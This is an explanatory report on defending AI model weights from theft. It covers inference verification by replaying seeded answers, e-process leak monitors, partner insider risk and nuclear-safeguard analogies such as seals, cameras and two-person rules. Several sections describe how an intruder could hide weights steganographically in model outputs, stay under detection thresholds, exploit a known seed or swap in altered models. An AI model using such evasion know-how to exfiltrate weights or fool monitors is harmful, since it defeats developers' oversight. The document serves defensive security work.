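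Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He doubted that the three companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve of it. He and Habryka then disagreed about the meaning of "insider". Karnofsky thought it naturally included people at other companies with authorised access, and cited CISA's definition. Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. He estimated that under the broader reading the standard would not protect against 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected that number to be 50 to 100.

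Karnofsky rejected that estimate because he did not believe thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre technician may well have. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why the policy used the wider phrase. He guessed it would be quite difficult for people with access only to the machines to extract the weights, and said he would push for clearer wording.

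Habryka's reading of the text is the stronger one. The 2025 standard attaches its definition of insiders to the words "internal employees", and it covers partners' data centres in a separate requirement. His case about the danger is weaker. He himself estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting in the next year. A critic replied that getting caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for less.

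The new policy has not settled the question. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, without specifying who employs them. It also still lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers.

Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access. These help against a dishonest technician, whose managers would want to know. They are much weaker against a dishonest executive if the partner's own staff run the logs, the network equipment and the doors, because the people running all three layers then report to that executive. An outbound limit on the partner's network would have the same weakness. To keep one layer independent, Anthropic would need its own staff or a third company to control a meter or a door record at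 the partner's site.

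## Checking a model server's answers on a second machine

Outbound limits have to let answers through, so an intruder who controls an inference server could hide small pieces of the weights in the wording of the answers, a technique called steganography. A content filter would probably miss this, because the answers would read like normal replies. The developer can instead repeat some requests on a second, trusted machine and compare the results, a method called inference verification.

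Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a scheme and calculated how much data could still get past it. The scheme is meant to catch intruders who hide a lot of data in each answer, and to limit the rest to a leak so slow that the model is out of date before the theft is complete. Many data centres take hours or days to respond to an incident, so a 200-day theft leaves them far more time to act than a one-day theft.

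### How a seed fixes the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a small program called the sampler uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A starting value called the seed determines the sampler's random numbers. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens.

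Suppose the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.60, "sofa" 0.30 and "floor" 0.10. One common kind of sampler lays these end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so "mat" covers 0 to 0.60, "sofa" 0.60 to 0.90 and "floor" the rest. If the seed produces 0.72, the sampler must pick "sofa". A server that returned "floor" would not have followed the seed, even though "floor" is a sensible word.

The two machines occasionally produce different words even when both run the model correctly. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on the type of chip and on how many requests the server is handling at once. If the second machine calculates a probability of 0.601 for "mat" instead of 0.600, a random draw of 0.72 still gives "sofa" on both machines, but a draw of 0.6005 gives "sofa" on the first and "mat" on the second. Mismatches between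 correctly running machines mostly occur when the draw is this close to the boundary between two words.

Mismatches are uncommon but too frequent to ignore. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when they replayed answers with the same seed. The mismatch rate depends on conditions on the server. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed, and the answers diverged at about 5% of the points in the text. On their own server running Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 0.2%.

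The experiments used a different sampler, common in commercial software, which adds a random number to each token's raw score and picks the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, gᵢ is a random number fixed by the seed, and T is the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. The verifier can measure a mismatch by subtracting the served token's total from the highest total. Rounding is a plausible explanation for a gap of 0.01 but not for a gap of 5.

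### Replaying a sample of answers

The scheme works as follows:

1. The API server, which passes messages between users and the inference server, logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and software.
2. A private random process selects some of the logged answers.
3. An isolated verification server runs its own copy of the model on each selected prompt and answer, and calculates which token the seed should have produced at each position.
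4. It estimates how likely honest rounding errors were to produce the token that the user received.
5. The security team investigates when too many tokens are implausible.

In step 3, the verification server uses the words the user received as the context for each position. If it generated its own answer instead, one harmless mismatch could change every word after it. Using the finished answer also lets the model process all positions together, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating the answer.

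The estimate in step 4 was imperfect. On the largest model tested, it gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of honest tokens. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before any randomness was applied. In their main results, a token with a poor score counts as "suspicious" if it was among the model's top eight choices and "dangerous" if it was not. A choice among eight tokens can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of hidden data, compared with about 16 bits for a choice from the whole vocabulary.

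A developer could also hold back every answer until it passes the check. This would prevent leaks as well as detect them, but the developer would have to replay all its traffic and users would wait longer. Checking a sample after delivery takes much less computing power.

### How many answers to check

Suppose an intruder has altered a fraction p of all answers, and the developer picks n answers at random. The number of altered answers in the sample, X, follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of drawing at least k of them is

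P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

For a single altered answer this simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a confidence of c, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of answers are altered, the developer must check 459 answers to be 99% sure of drawing at least one altered answer. One altered answer may not be enough to recognise an attack. To draw at least 100 with the same confidence, the developer must check 12,460, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

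These numbers barely depend on the total traffic. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per answer, sends 500 million answers. Checking 12,460 of them means checking about one in 40,000. An intruder can make detection less likely by altering fewer answers, but this also slows the theft. If the intruder altered one answer in 10,000, the developer would need to check about 46,000 to be 99% sure of drawing an altered one, but the data would leak 100 times more slowly than if the intruder altered 1%.

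### The limit on hidden data

To show that the limit holds for any hiding method, Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game. An adversary inside the server receives a secret string of n random bits, which stands for the weights, and must send it to a partner outside using only an answer of ℓ tokens. A "warden" sees the answer and the seed, then blocks the answer or lets it through. The adversary wins if the answer gets through and the partner recovers all n bits.

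The proof works by counting. If the warden blocks any answer whose average improbability exceeds τ bits per token, at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers can get through. The partner can learn only which of them arrived, so the adversary's chance of winning, beyond blind guessing, is at most

(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ

With a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token answer can carry at most 50 bits, even if the partner knows the seed and has a copy of the model's probabilities. The theorem also limits the false-alarm rate, but at any useful threshold that limit is above 100%, so the actual rate has to be measured in experiments.

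If the partner doesn't know the seed, the limit can be tighter. If rounding errors leave two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else, the adversary can send little more than 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits in 500 tokens. This also requires further conditions on how the system generates its random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an intruder might find prompts that produce more near-ties than the assumed 2%. They also give a bound for a stricter design, which they present as stronger still, but its formula gives about 0.86 bits per token with the same figures. The formula as printed therefore probably contains a mistake.

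### What the second server must not share with the first

The mathematics applies only if the intruder cannot also control the check. Both servers need the same model, prompts, settings and seeds, so they can never be completely separate. The table shows what the developer should keep out of the inference server's control.

| Part of the system | How to keep it separate | What an intruder could do otherwise |
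|---|---|---|
| Administrators and logins | A different team with its own credentials | Switch off the check, or make it pass everything |
| Software releases | Simple code that changes rarely and has its own release process | Send the same malicious update to both servers, so that they agree |
| Record of answers | The API server writes it to a tamper-evident log | Log an honest answer and send the user a different one |
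| Choice of answers to check | A private random process | Alter only the answers that nobody will check |
| Source of the seeds | A trusted system, with a limit on retries | Choose seeds whose honest answers happen to carry the data |
| Outbound network connection | Almost closed, since the server only needs to report results | Steal the weights from the verification server instead |

The verification server creates a new risk because it holds another copy of the weights. Its outbound limit can be very low, though, because it only needs to send a short report for each answer. The server also handles users' conversations, so its logs need protection to preserve users' privacy. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that staff could first look at counts of suspicious tokens, listed under temporary pseudonyms, and read the conversations only if a count is high.

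They also suggest running several verification servers under independent teams, or using a version of the software from before the intrusion. The older version guards against a malicious update, but only if the developer knows roughly when the intrusion began.

Making the second server more independent also makes the check less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results when both servers had the same chips and software, because untampered servers then disagreed least often. With different chips, the check still caught large changes but sometimes missed the smallest. A developer that buys the second server from another supplier avoids some shared flaws but has to tolerate more harmless mismatches, which makes an intruder harder to detect.

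Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a second copy of the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), an ordinary processor checked a sampled proof for a 70-billion-parameter model in 46 seconds without access to the weights. But running the model in a provable form and producing the proof took about 13.9 hours for a single inference. That is too slow for a public service, so replay is the practical option for now.

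### Results on four open models

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position and calculated the most data any intruder could have hidden in those choices, but did not try particular attacks.

On the 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left a thief less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum capacity for sending out stolen data, which makes theft more than 200 times slower. If a service sends a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the check slightly less effective.

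The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The paper has no results tables, but its graphs show false positives in percent, which supports 0.01%. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false positive at a rate of 0.01%, and more than 99% would at 1%.

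The 200-day example is a rough guide. It assumes that each byte of text can carry a byte of weights, but a token of about 4.5 bytes can carry only about two, so both times in the example should be more than twice as long. It also assumes that the intruder can send any token. An intruder whose answers must read naturally could not use the full capacity even without the check, so the check slows that intruder by a factor of less than 200.

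Two later findings shorten the delay. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found that the slowdown falls from 200 times to about 100 in the worst case. The example also assumes that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimated that thieves could compress weights up to 16 times with little loss. Together these would reduce 200 days to about six, which is still enough time to respond if the response is prompt.

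### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A developer that checks answers every day also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose it tests each answer separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test. After 100 honest answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, and after 500 it is over 99%. The same problem occurs when scientists keep collecting data until a result looks significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s.

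Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but helps a patient intruder, who can keep every answer just below it. The developer can detect such a leak only by adding up weak evidence from many answers. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to do this.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) propose a way to combine the evidence in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. For every model, this rule gave a false alarm on more than 98% of the honest streams within 250 answers. This is expected with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token. For example, the honest test answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, which would produce about seven false positives.

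### Accumulating evidence with an e-process

Their method uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that the developer can check as often as it likes. Ramdas and colleagues explain e-processes in terms of betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly that the server is dishonest, at odds that are fair if the server is honest. No betting strategy makes money on average against an honest server, so a large fortune is evidence of dishonesty.

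Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues bet on whether each answer contains a mismatch too wide for rounding to be a likely cause. Betting on mismatches of any size would be almost useless, since between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. They use seven definitions of "too wide", run a separate bet on each, and average the seven fortunes. This lets the monitor respond both to many small mismatches and to a few large ones.

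After each answer, the monitor multiplies each fortune by

E = 1 + λ × (A − q)

The variable A is 1 if the answer contains a telltale mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before it examines the answer.

In a single bet with q = 0.10 and λ = 2, a telltale mismatch multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If an honest server produces a telltale mismatch in 10% of its answers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. The next table shows a compromised server that produces telltale mismatches more often.

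| Answer | Telltale mismatch? | Multiplier | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.8 | 6.27 |
| 4 | No | 0.8 | 5.02 |
| 5 | Yes | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| 6 | No | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| 7 | Yes | 2.8 | 31.5 |
| 8 | Yes | 2.8 | 88.1 |
| 9 | No | 0.8 | 70.5 |
| 10 | Yes | 2.8 | 197 |
| 11 | No | 0.8 | 158 |
| 12 | Yes | 2.8 | 442 |

The alarm sounds at the twelfth answer, when the evidence passes the threshold of 200. The seven mismatches in those twelve answers were conclusive together, though no single answer was. An honest server with one mismatch in ten answers would have finished those ten with evidence of only 2.8 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.38.

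The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) sets out in its general form. For an honest server,

P(evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An example with 1,000 gamblers shows why. Each starts with one unit, makes only fair bets and stops if they reach 200. Because the bets are fair, the gamblers' expected total is never more than 1,000 units, so on average no more than five can have reached 200, however long they play. With α = 0.005, the chance that an honest server ever triggers the alarm is therefore at most 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they underestimated q, which gives a total of 1% over unlimited time.

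The true rate is probably lower. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the inequality can considerably overstate the risk, partly because the evidence often jumps well past the threshold, as it did from 158 to 442 in the example.

The size of the bet matters most for slow leaks. If an intruder raises the rate of telltale mismatches from 10% to only 15%, a gambler who always bets λ = 2 will tend to lose money. The monitor therefore estimates the current rate, r, from earlier answers and sets

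λ = (r − q) / (q × (1 − q))

The bet stays between zero and 0.5/q. At a rate of 15%, the best bet is about 0.56, and the evidence would typically reach 200 after about 430 answers. At 11%, that would take about 9,800 answers. A busy service could replay that many in a day, so even a small excess would eventually show if q is accurate.

The experiments estimated q from only 125 honest answers per model, so the method had to set q well above the observed rate. If 12 of 125 answers contain a telltale mismatch, the observed rate is 9.6%, but the method sets q at about 21%. An intruder could then double the honest mismatch rate without that bet ever gaining much. With 125,000 answers and the same observed rate, q would be about 9.9%. A developer with a large service could easily collect that many answers, so the published results may understate what the method can detect.

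### What the e-process caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models against two kinds of simulated intruder. The first could not see the seed, so it often changed tokens where an honest server would have produced no mismatch. The second knew the seed and could make its changes look like honest mismatches. For each setting, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers from the same 250 test answers.

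| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Median answers before alarm, seed hidden | Highest leak tested with seed known (bits per token) | Streams of that leak caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the intruder who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms. The simple rule missed all of that intruder's streams. The 1,000 streams all reuse the same 250 answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be.

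The results against the intruder who had the seed depended on how noisy the honest model was. The monitor failed on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest tokens differed between machines three to four times as often as those of the other two models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so a tiny rounding error may send a token through a different part of the model. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

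Slower leaks were also harder to catch. For Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught all the streams that leaked 0.026 bits per token but only 5.6% of those that leaked 0.010.

A service that sends a terabyte of text a day produces about 220 billion tokens. An intruder who leaked 0.030 bits per token undetected could steal about 0.8 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than three years, or about ten weeks with 16-fold compression. But a 32-byte decryption key could leak in about 30 answers, so keys for the weights should never be on an inference server in a form that its software can read, although the server still needs some way to decrypt the model.

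The contrast between the two intruders is a strong reason to hide the seed. If the inference server runs the sampler, anyone who takes over the server can probably see the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest running the sampler on an isolated machine, which would choose each token using probabilities from the inference server. In their simulation, the partner outside also needed the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which some companies' interfaces don't provide. Withholding them would block these particular attacks, but an intruder could still use a slower method that needs only the text.

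### When calibration stops applying

The 1% limit on false alarms depends on future honest answers containing telltale mismatches no more often than the honest answers used to set q. The model, chips, software and mix of prompts should therefore stay the same. A new chip, or a customer who suddenly sends millions of unusual prompts, could cause more mismatches in honest answers and trigger an alarm with no intruder present.

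The experiments were easier than real use because the servers handled one request at a time. A busy service processes many requests together, and the size of these batches is a major source of rounding differences. A developer would have to calibrate under its real workload and recalibrate after each significant change.

Each recalibration needs a period when the developer is confident that nobody has compromised the server. If an intruder is already leaking data, the monitor will treat the leak as normal. The developer could calibrate on new machines before they serve the public, but it would have to send them a realistic mix of requests.

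The guarantee also covers only one monitor and one calibration. If a developer runs separate monitors on 1,000 servers, it should expect up to ten false alarms. If it runs a single monitor for all of them, a leak from one server may go unnoticed among the legitimate answers from the other 999. Rinberg and colleagues point out that no grouping works against every attack, since an intruder might spread the data across many users or many machines.

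### Altered models and forbidden requests

Replay can also reveal that a server is running a different model from the approved one. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. Within 300 tokens, their check reliably identified a model with weights stored in a cruder 4-bit form. It usually detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens and some subtler changes within a few thousand. They also tried changing the temperature to disguise an altered model. This got past a simpler check that measured only how probable the text was, but not past the comparison with the seed.

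This gives developers an everyday reason to run the check. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed, and sometimes added Thai or Chinese characters to English replies. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three of the main papers on replay. In one of them, Rinberg and co-authors thank a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, without naming the company.

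The same comparison should expose an insider who secretly replaces a model with a version that has no safety training, at least on prompts where the two behave differently. A backdoor would be much harder to find, because the sample might never include the input that triggers it. If the insider can add the altered model to the list of approved versions, both servers will load it and their answers will match. The people who run the inference servers should therefore not be able to edit that list.

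Replay does not stop an authorised user from asking for something forbidden. If an evaluator with access to a "helpful-only" model asks it for help with a cyberattack, and the server returns the model's actual answer, the second machine will reproduce that answer and show no discrepancy. Replay would not have detected the contractors' unauthorised questions to Claude Mythos Preview either. The log that supplies the verification server does contain these requests, but somebody has to check who sent them and what they asked for.

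## Nuclear safeguards: seals, cameras and two people in the room

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, monitors sites whose operators may be the adversary, so its inspectors check site records against their own measurements, seals and cameras. An AI developer has a similar problem when it keeps weights in a data centre where its partner runs every layer.

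According to its summary of 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states that year and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It also reports that it verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras in 2023. The agency looks for diversion, the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use to make weapons or for unknown purposes, and hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from attempting it. Each state, not the IAEA, is responsible for protecting its own plants and material against thieves and disloyal staff, though the IAEA publishes advice on how to do so.

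### Accounting for the material

The main safeguard is bookkeeping. At the end of each period, the operator measures its stock and compares the result with its records:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. Its records should therefore show 510 kg. If the operator finds 507 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may be only measurement error, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, inspectors estimate σ, the typical size of the measurement error in this result, and traditionally treat a gap of more than 2σ or 3σ as significant.

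The agency's benchmark for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. If the standard deviation of the measurement error (σ) is 1 kg, a loss of 8 kg is obvious. If σ is 4 kg and the alarm threshold is 2σ, an operator who removes 8 kg has about an even chance of going undetected.

An operator can also empty some containers and leave their entries in the books unchanged. The books then balance, and inspectors can find the loss only by measuring the containers themselves. They measure a random sample of

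n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get the target amount. If a store holds 100 containers of 2 kg each, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty four. Inspectors who measure 44 containers have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four.

The time inspectors have to detect a theft depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A limit on outbound data involves the same comparison between the time a thief needs to copy the weights and the time the defender needs to detect the theft.

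### Seals and cameras

Inspectors don't have time to measure everything on every visit, so they use seals and cameras to check whether a container has stayed shut since they last measured its contents. If it has, they don't need to measure them again.

A seal shows that someone has opened a container, but it doesn't stop them from opening it. Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* describes a device no larger than a coin that an inspector can fix to a container or hatch and check years later. The COBRA seal has a fibre-optic cable, and closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. According to the IAEA, the inspector shines a light through the cable, photographs the pattern and compares it with a new photograph at the next visit. A replacement seal would produce a different pattern. Electronic seals run on batteries and log every opening. With any seal, inspectors must also examine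 the wire and the container, because a thief could cut a hole in the back of the container and leave the seal intact.

According to the IAEA, its newer cameras have tamper-indicating housings, three layers of cryptographic protection and batteries that last a long time without outside power, so an operator can't stop one from recording just by cutting the electricity. The agency sets the time between pictures according to how long removing material would take, since a camera that takes one picture every ten minutes could miss a door that is open for five. Remote equipment also reports on its own condition, much as a server can send heartbeat messages to show that its log is still running.

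A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because a worker may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA settles the question by checking the material itself. If the operator's explanations and routine inspections don't provide enough information, the agency can request a special inspection, which may cover places inspectors don't normally visit. Google's investigator closed the case against Linwei Ding without taking the equivalent step of searching Ding's past transfers.

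### Two devices with no common weakness

Where material is hard to measure again, the IAEA normally uses dual containment and surveillance. The 2001 edition of its glossary defines this as covering each plausible diversion route with two devices that are "functionally independent and are not subject to a common tampering or failure ...". They could be two different types of seal, or a seal and a camera. A second camera of the same kind counts only as a backup, because a trick that defeats one would probably defeat the other. The 2022 edition keeps dual measures but omits the independence condition. The older wording is more useful for protecting model weights because it covers both sabotage and accidents.

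Take a storeroom with one door, a seal on the door and a battery-powered camera facing it.

| Seal | Camera | What the inspectors know | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Working | Nobody used the door | Accept the result |
| Broken | Working | Whether anyone opened the door, and roughly what they carried | Study the footage and check the contents |
| Intact | Dark | The door almost certainly stayed shut | Examine the seal and walls, and find out why the camera failed |
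| Broken | Dark | Only what was inside at the last visit | Measure the contents again |

If one device fails, the other still provides useful evidence, but not enough for the IAEA to accept the result. Under the 2001 rules, both devices must have worked as specified, their data must support the operator's declarations, and neither may show signs of tampering. Even a failure of the room's lighting requires follow-up. A developer protecting model weights should likewise investigate immediately if its storage log stops, even if its traffic meter looks normal, because the meter is then the only working detector on that route.

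The seal and the camera stay independent only if their data don't pass through the same computer. A thief who broke through the back wall might avoid both devices, which is another reason for inspectors to examine the whole room.

### Iran's control over cameras and inspectors

Under a 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and other countries, the IAEA monitored Iran's nuclear programme with seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections. The monitoring detected violations, including one in July 2019, when inspectors reported that Iran had exceeded the agreement's limit on enriched uranium. *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a CNN investigation republished by Egypt Independent, reports that Iran disabled cameras and subjected inspectors to invasive searches as its cooperation declined.

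As long as inspectors could enter the sites, they could measure the declared uranium without the cameras. But Iran kept inspectors out of its enrichment sites after Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. Before war broke out in February 2026, the agency had reported 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites*. In February the agency stopped all inspections in Iran because of the fighting, and by June it had resumed only one, at the Bushehr power station, its director general told the board (IAEA, 2026).

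Without cameras or inspectors at the enrichment sites, the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Yeshiva World's *UN Nuclear Agency Boss Says Inspectors Will Visit Iran’s Nuclear Sites* reports that some experts feared Iran was moving it to undeclared places. The IAEA (2026) had warned Iran in January that, without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. On 9 September its board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

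The cameras and the inspectors were technically separate, but both depended on Iran's permission, so one government could stop them. The agency still knew that it could no longer see the material, and it could report this. A developer that puts a meter or camera in a partner's data centre should likewise agree in advance that any loss of access counts as an alarm.

The monitor's need for cooperation can also affect its judgement. A former IAEA official and a former US diplomat told CNN that the agency had sometimes played down problems, partly to avoid confrontation with Iran. An AI developer that depends on a cloud company for its computers could be tempted to do the same.

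### The two-person rule

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in a plant's most sensitive areas, for example through the two-person rule. Under this rule, two authorised people must have a clear view of each other and of the material. Both need enough training to recognise an unauthorised action and a way to report it in time.

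Under the nuclear two-person rule, the second person watches the work itself, whereas in Google's two-party authorization the approver agrees to a request and may not see what happens next. In a server room, the second person must therefore know which cable or drive belongs where, and a guard who cannot tell a routine repair from the theft of a drive doesn't meet the standard.

The second person also gives investigators a witness. Complacency and collusion weaken the rule, as they weaken Google's approvals. The IAEA advises managers to rotate partners where possible, and it admits that collusion is hard to evaluate because people with different access and knowledge could work together in so many combinations. An insider might also stage an emergency to distract colleagues, so the agency wants planners to assume that one of the responders could be an adversary.

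Insiders carried out or assisted nearly all the known thefts and acts of sabotage at nuclear sites whose circumstances are understood, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017). In 2014 someone inside Belgium's Doel-4 power station drained the lubricant from its turbine. The damage shut the plant for months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Three years later the saboteur was still unidentified, so the plant's records were not enough to single out one person. If a two-person rule had applied at the turbine, a trained partner would have had to take part, ignore the sabotage or raise the alarm.

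The two-person rule can't stop an insider who works over a network. The IAEA warns that an insider with privileged computer access might remotely compromise physically separate assets at the same time. For computer systems, it therefore relies less on barriers that slow an intruder and more on prevention, detection and response. An AI developer needs the two-person rule for physical access to its racks and a separate approval rule for its administrators' commands.

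### Methods that work for drives and racks

Drives are easier to account for than plutonium because people can count them exactly. If a data centre starts the month with 10,000 drives, receives 200 and destroys 150, it should have 10,050, and any other number needs an explanation. The data centre should have a list of every drive's serial number and location, with a record of destruction for each one destroyed. Someone who doesn't handle the drives should keep the list.

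The IAEA's sampling formula works less well for model weights, because a single drive can hold a whole model. D is then 1, and inspectors need to check 900 out of 1,000 drives for a 90% chance of noticing that one is missing, whereas 44 out of 100 containers were enough for plutonium. A developer should therefore have software check every connected drive continually and use physical inspection only for drives on shelves.

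Unannounced visits also help, but only against slow thieves. Inspectors who visit on 12 random days a year have about a 65% chance of coming while a drive is missing for 30 days, but only about a 3% chance if a thief copies the drive and returns it after one day. A seal is a better defence against a short theft, because inspectors can tell from the broken seal that someone removed the drive, even after it is back in place.

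The IAEA makes random visits more effective with "mailbox declarations". The operator of a fuel plant might send details of its stock and shipments to a secure mailbox every day, before it knows whether inspectors are coming, so it can't adjust its figures to suit the visit. A data centre could do the same by recording its daily drive inventory in a tamper-evident log. The agency also inspects several sites at once so that operators can't move material between them and have it counted twice. A developer that keeps backups in two data centres could count them at both on the same afternoon.

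Seals suit archived drives that nobody should touch, but they are a nuisance on busy servers because technicians often have to replace parts. If 1% of 10,000 drives fail each year, technicians will break about two seals a week. A developer could monitor these repairs by sending two people to each one, recording the old and new seal numbers, and checking the footage from a camera with its own battery.

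The developer and the data centre's owner could share some equipment, as the IAEA sometimes does with a state or an operator under written procedures that protect the independence of its conclusions. They could share a camera, for example, if each received its own authenticated copy of the pictures. They would still need another device on the same route, since a fault in the camera would affect both copies.

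### A copied file leaves no shortfall

Stealing 8 kg of plutonium reduces a plant's stock by 8 kg, but someone can copy a two-terabyte model without removing the original or changing its hash. Even a perfect inventory of the developer's own files would show nothing missing, so the developer has to account for copies, storage media and movements of data.

| What to count | What to compare | What a mismatch could reveal |
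|---|---|---|
| Copies | Approved copies and the files that a search of all storage finds | A forgotten backup or an unauthorised copy |
| Storage media | Drives received, minus those destroyed or shipped, and drives present | A stolen or misplaced drive |
| Data flows | Bytes read from storage and bytes that reached approved destinations | A copy on its way out |

The developer can search only its own systems, so its count of copies leaves out any that have already been taken elsewhere. The count of drives leaves out a personal drive that a thief brings in, fills and takes home. The IAEA recommends blocking or controlling removable media on sensitive systems and searching people both when they enter and when they leave. Nuclear plants can also put radiation detectors at the exits, with metal detectors beside them to catch shielding. Radiation detectors can't detect weights on a drive, so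 guards have to look for the drive itself.

Data flows therefore matter most. Inspectors can check even a sealed archive for signs of copying, because many solid-state drives record how much data has been read from them in total. If an archived drive's total has risen by two terabytes since the last inspection, somebody has probably copied the model. A thief could avoid raising the total by reading the memory chips directly, but would first have to break the seal and take the drive apart.

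The developer also has less time to react than the IAEA. Even plutonium metal takes a week or more to turn into weapon parts, but a thief with suitable computers can start running stolen weights almost immediately. Encryption can restore some of the delay because the thief must decrypt the weights before using them, a little like having to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. But decryption may take only seconds if the thief already has the key, so the key should be in another building, under the control of people who can't reach the drives.

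## The 2026 standards for protecting weights: RAND's SL3 controls, the SL5 draft and the secure data centre design

RAND defined five security levels in 2024 and offered them as guidelines, not requirements. Three documents from 2026 describe in more detail what a developer would have to build. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts part of a standard for SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 site for running finished models.

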